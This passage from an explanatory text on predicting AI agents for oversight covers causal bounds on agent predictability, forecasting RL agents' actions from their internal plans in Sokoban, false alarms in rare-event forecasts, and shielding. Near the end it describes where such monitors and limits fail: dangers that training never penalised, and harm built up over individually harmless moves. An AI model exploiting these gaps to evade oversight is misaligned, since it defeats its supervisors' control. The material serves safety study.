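| Type | Usual blood pressure | Before the drug, both models: treatment 0 / 1 | With the drug, model A: 0 / 1 | With the drug, model B: 0 / 1 |
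|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Before the drug, the agent prefers treatment 1 under either model. With the drug, it still prefers treatment 1 if it has model A but switches to treatment 0 if it has model B. More records from before the drug would not help the observer, because both models produce the same ones.

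She can still work out a range for what the agent believes. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, and among them treatment 1 cures one more type, which puts it 20 percentage points ahead. Nobody has seen the other three types at level 1, and they make up 60% of patients, so they could add or subtract up to 60 points. The agent could therefore believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better.

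In this simple case, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 is

$$q\,g - (1-q)$$

where $q$ is the share of patients who already had the blood pressure that the drug sets, and $g$ is how much better treatment 1 works among them. Here $q$ is 0.4 and $g$ is 0.5, which gives −0.4. The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the result is above zero. Since $g$ cannot exceed 1, this requires more than half of the patients to have been at the new level already. If 90% were, and treatment 1 worked 30 points better among them, the result would be 0.17 and she could be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1.

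Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when the agent has only two possible actions. When it has ten, a weakly predictable agent may still take any of nine. Weak predictability therefore guarantees safety only if the observer can rule out the dangerous action.

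The range changes with what the observer can assume:

| Assumption | Possible advantage of treatment 1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs match the records exactly | −40 to +80 |
| Its beliefs differ slightly from the records | −55 to +88 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, which fits at least 90% of recoveries | −64 to +82 |
| Blood pressure changes in some unknown way | −100 to +100 |

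In the last case, Bellot and colleagues prove that no record, however long, lets the observer rule out any action. Records from several environments narrow the range of possible actions, and so does knowing which factors cause which. For example, if the observer also knew how the agent behaved when other patients took the drug, the problem in the table would disappear.

These ranges cover every internal model that fits the records, including implausible ones, without indicating which are likely. A doctor who knows how the drug works may reasonably expect model A and predict the agent's actions correctly, but without any guarantee. Guarantees are harder to obtain in practice than in theory because real agents make mistakes about their training environment and do not always choose the best action.

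### Forecasts from an agent's own plan

An observer who can see an agent's internal calculations can use them, as well as its past behaviour, to predict its actions. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much this helps in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained four agents. MuZero and Thinker plan by trying out actions in a learned model of the game. DRC has no such model but behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA does not plan.

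For each agent, the researchers trained a separate program to forecast its next five actions, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right. With 50,000 training examples, the program forecast MuZero correctly 40% of the time from the current position and action. When also given the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most, it was right 87% of the time. If errors were independent from step to step, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Forecasts based on this sequence can still be wrong because MuZero plans again at every step and may choose a different action.

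Thinker's plans helped about as much. The neuron activity in DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately, possibly because any plans there are hard to read.

The researchers also forecast the actions of DRC and IMPALA by running each agent in a learned model of the game. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the model was almost exact. They then made the model worse in three ways, for example by replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, which the model could not predict. Action forecasts based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. An agent can plan adequately with a poor model, but an agent simulated in one may meet situations it never met in training and behave differently.

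These results fit the skill argument, which concerns people predicting without a machine's help. Here the agent does the difficult work, and the forecaster only reads the result. Levy and colleagues' forecaster for language models also predicted better when it could read the target's written reasoning. But Chung and colleagues tested programs in one game and did not show the plans to people. In a 2023 experiment they cite, by Kandul and colleagues, people predicted other people's performance better than an AI agent's, so people may need the plan more than programs do.

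Plans also help people predict an agent in a new situation, because the agent makes its plan in that situation. If the agent's model of the situation is wrong, its plan may still show which action comes next but not what the action will cause.

### When forecasting a few events is enough

A supervisor may only need to know whether an agent is about to do something dangerous, not most of what it will do. A passenger in an automated car, for example, does not have to predict every small turn of the wheel if she can be sure the car will not run a red light.

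Chung and colleagues tested this kind of forecast by coloring a random empty square blue and trying to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Access to MuZero's and Thinker's plans made the forecasts much better, but access to the neuron activity of DRC and IMPALA did not help. The blue square had no effect on reward, so those two agents may have ignored it. For the same reason, a danger that an agent's training did not penalize may not show up in its internal activity.

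Forecasts of rare events also produce many false alarms. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network to forecast whether a person's next move would be a blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They tested it on equal numbers of blunders and other moves. Suppose such a forecaster catches 75% of blunders and raises a false alarm on 25% of other moves. In the balanced test, 75% of its alarms would be correct, but if only 5% of moves in real games are blunders, about 14% would be. A supervisor who stopped an agent at every alarm would usually be stopping it unnecessarily, a problem Chung and colleagues also warn about.

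Engineers can sometimes limit what an agent can do instead of predicting its actions. A method called shielding blocks any action that would break a fixed rule. If a robot arm cannot exceed a safe speed near people, they can be sure it will not hit them at full speed without predicting its path. The limit has to work whatever the agent intends, so it does not depend on the agent's skill or on how well its past behavior covers the new situation.

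Such limits are enough if engineers can describe the danger in advance, detect it in time, and block every action that leads to it. Contact force, speed and access to a file often meet these conditions. Limits are weaker when harm builds up over several actions that are harmless on their own. In the tag-team games, the weak player on Leela's side did worse than the one on TREE's side even when no strong program had made either of the previous two moves. TREE had steered the game towards positions that were harder for its opponents, and a rule that checked its moves one at a time would not have blocked any of them.
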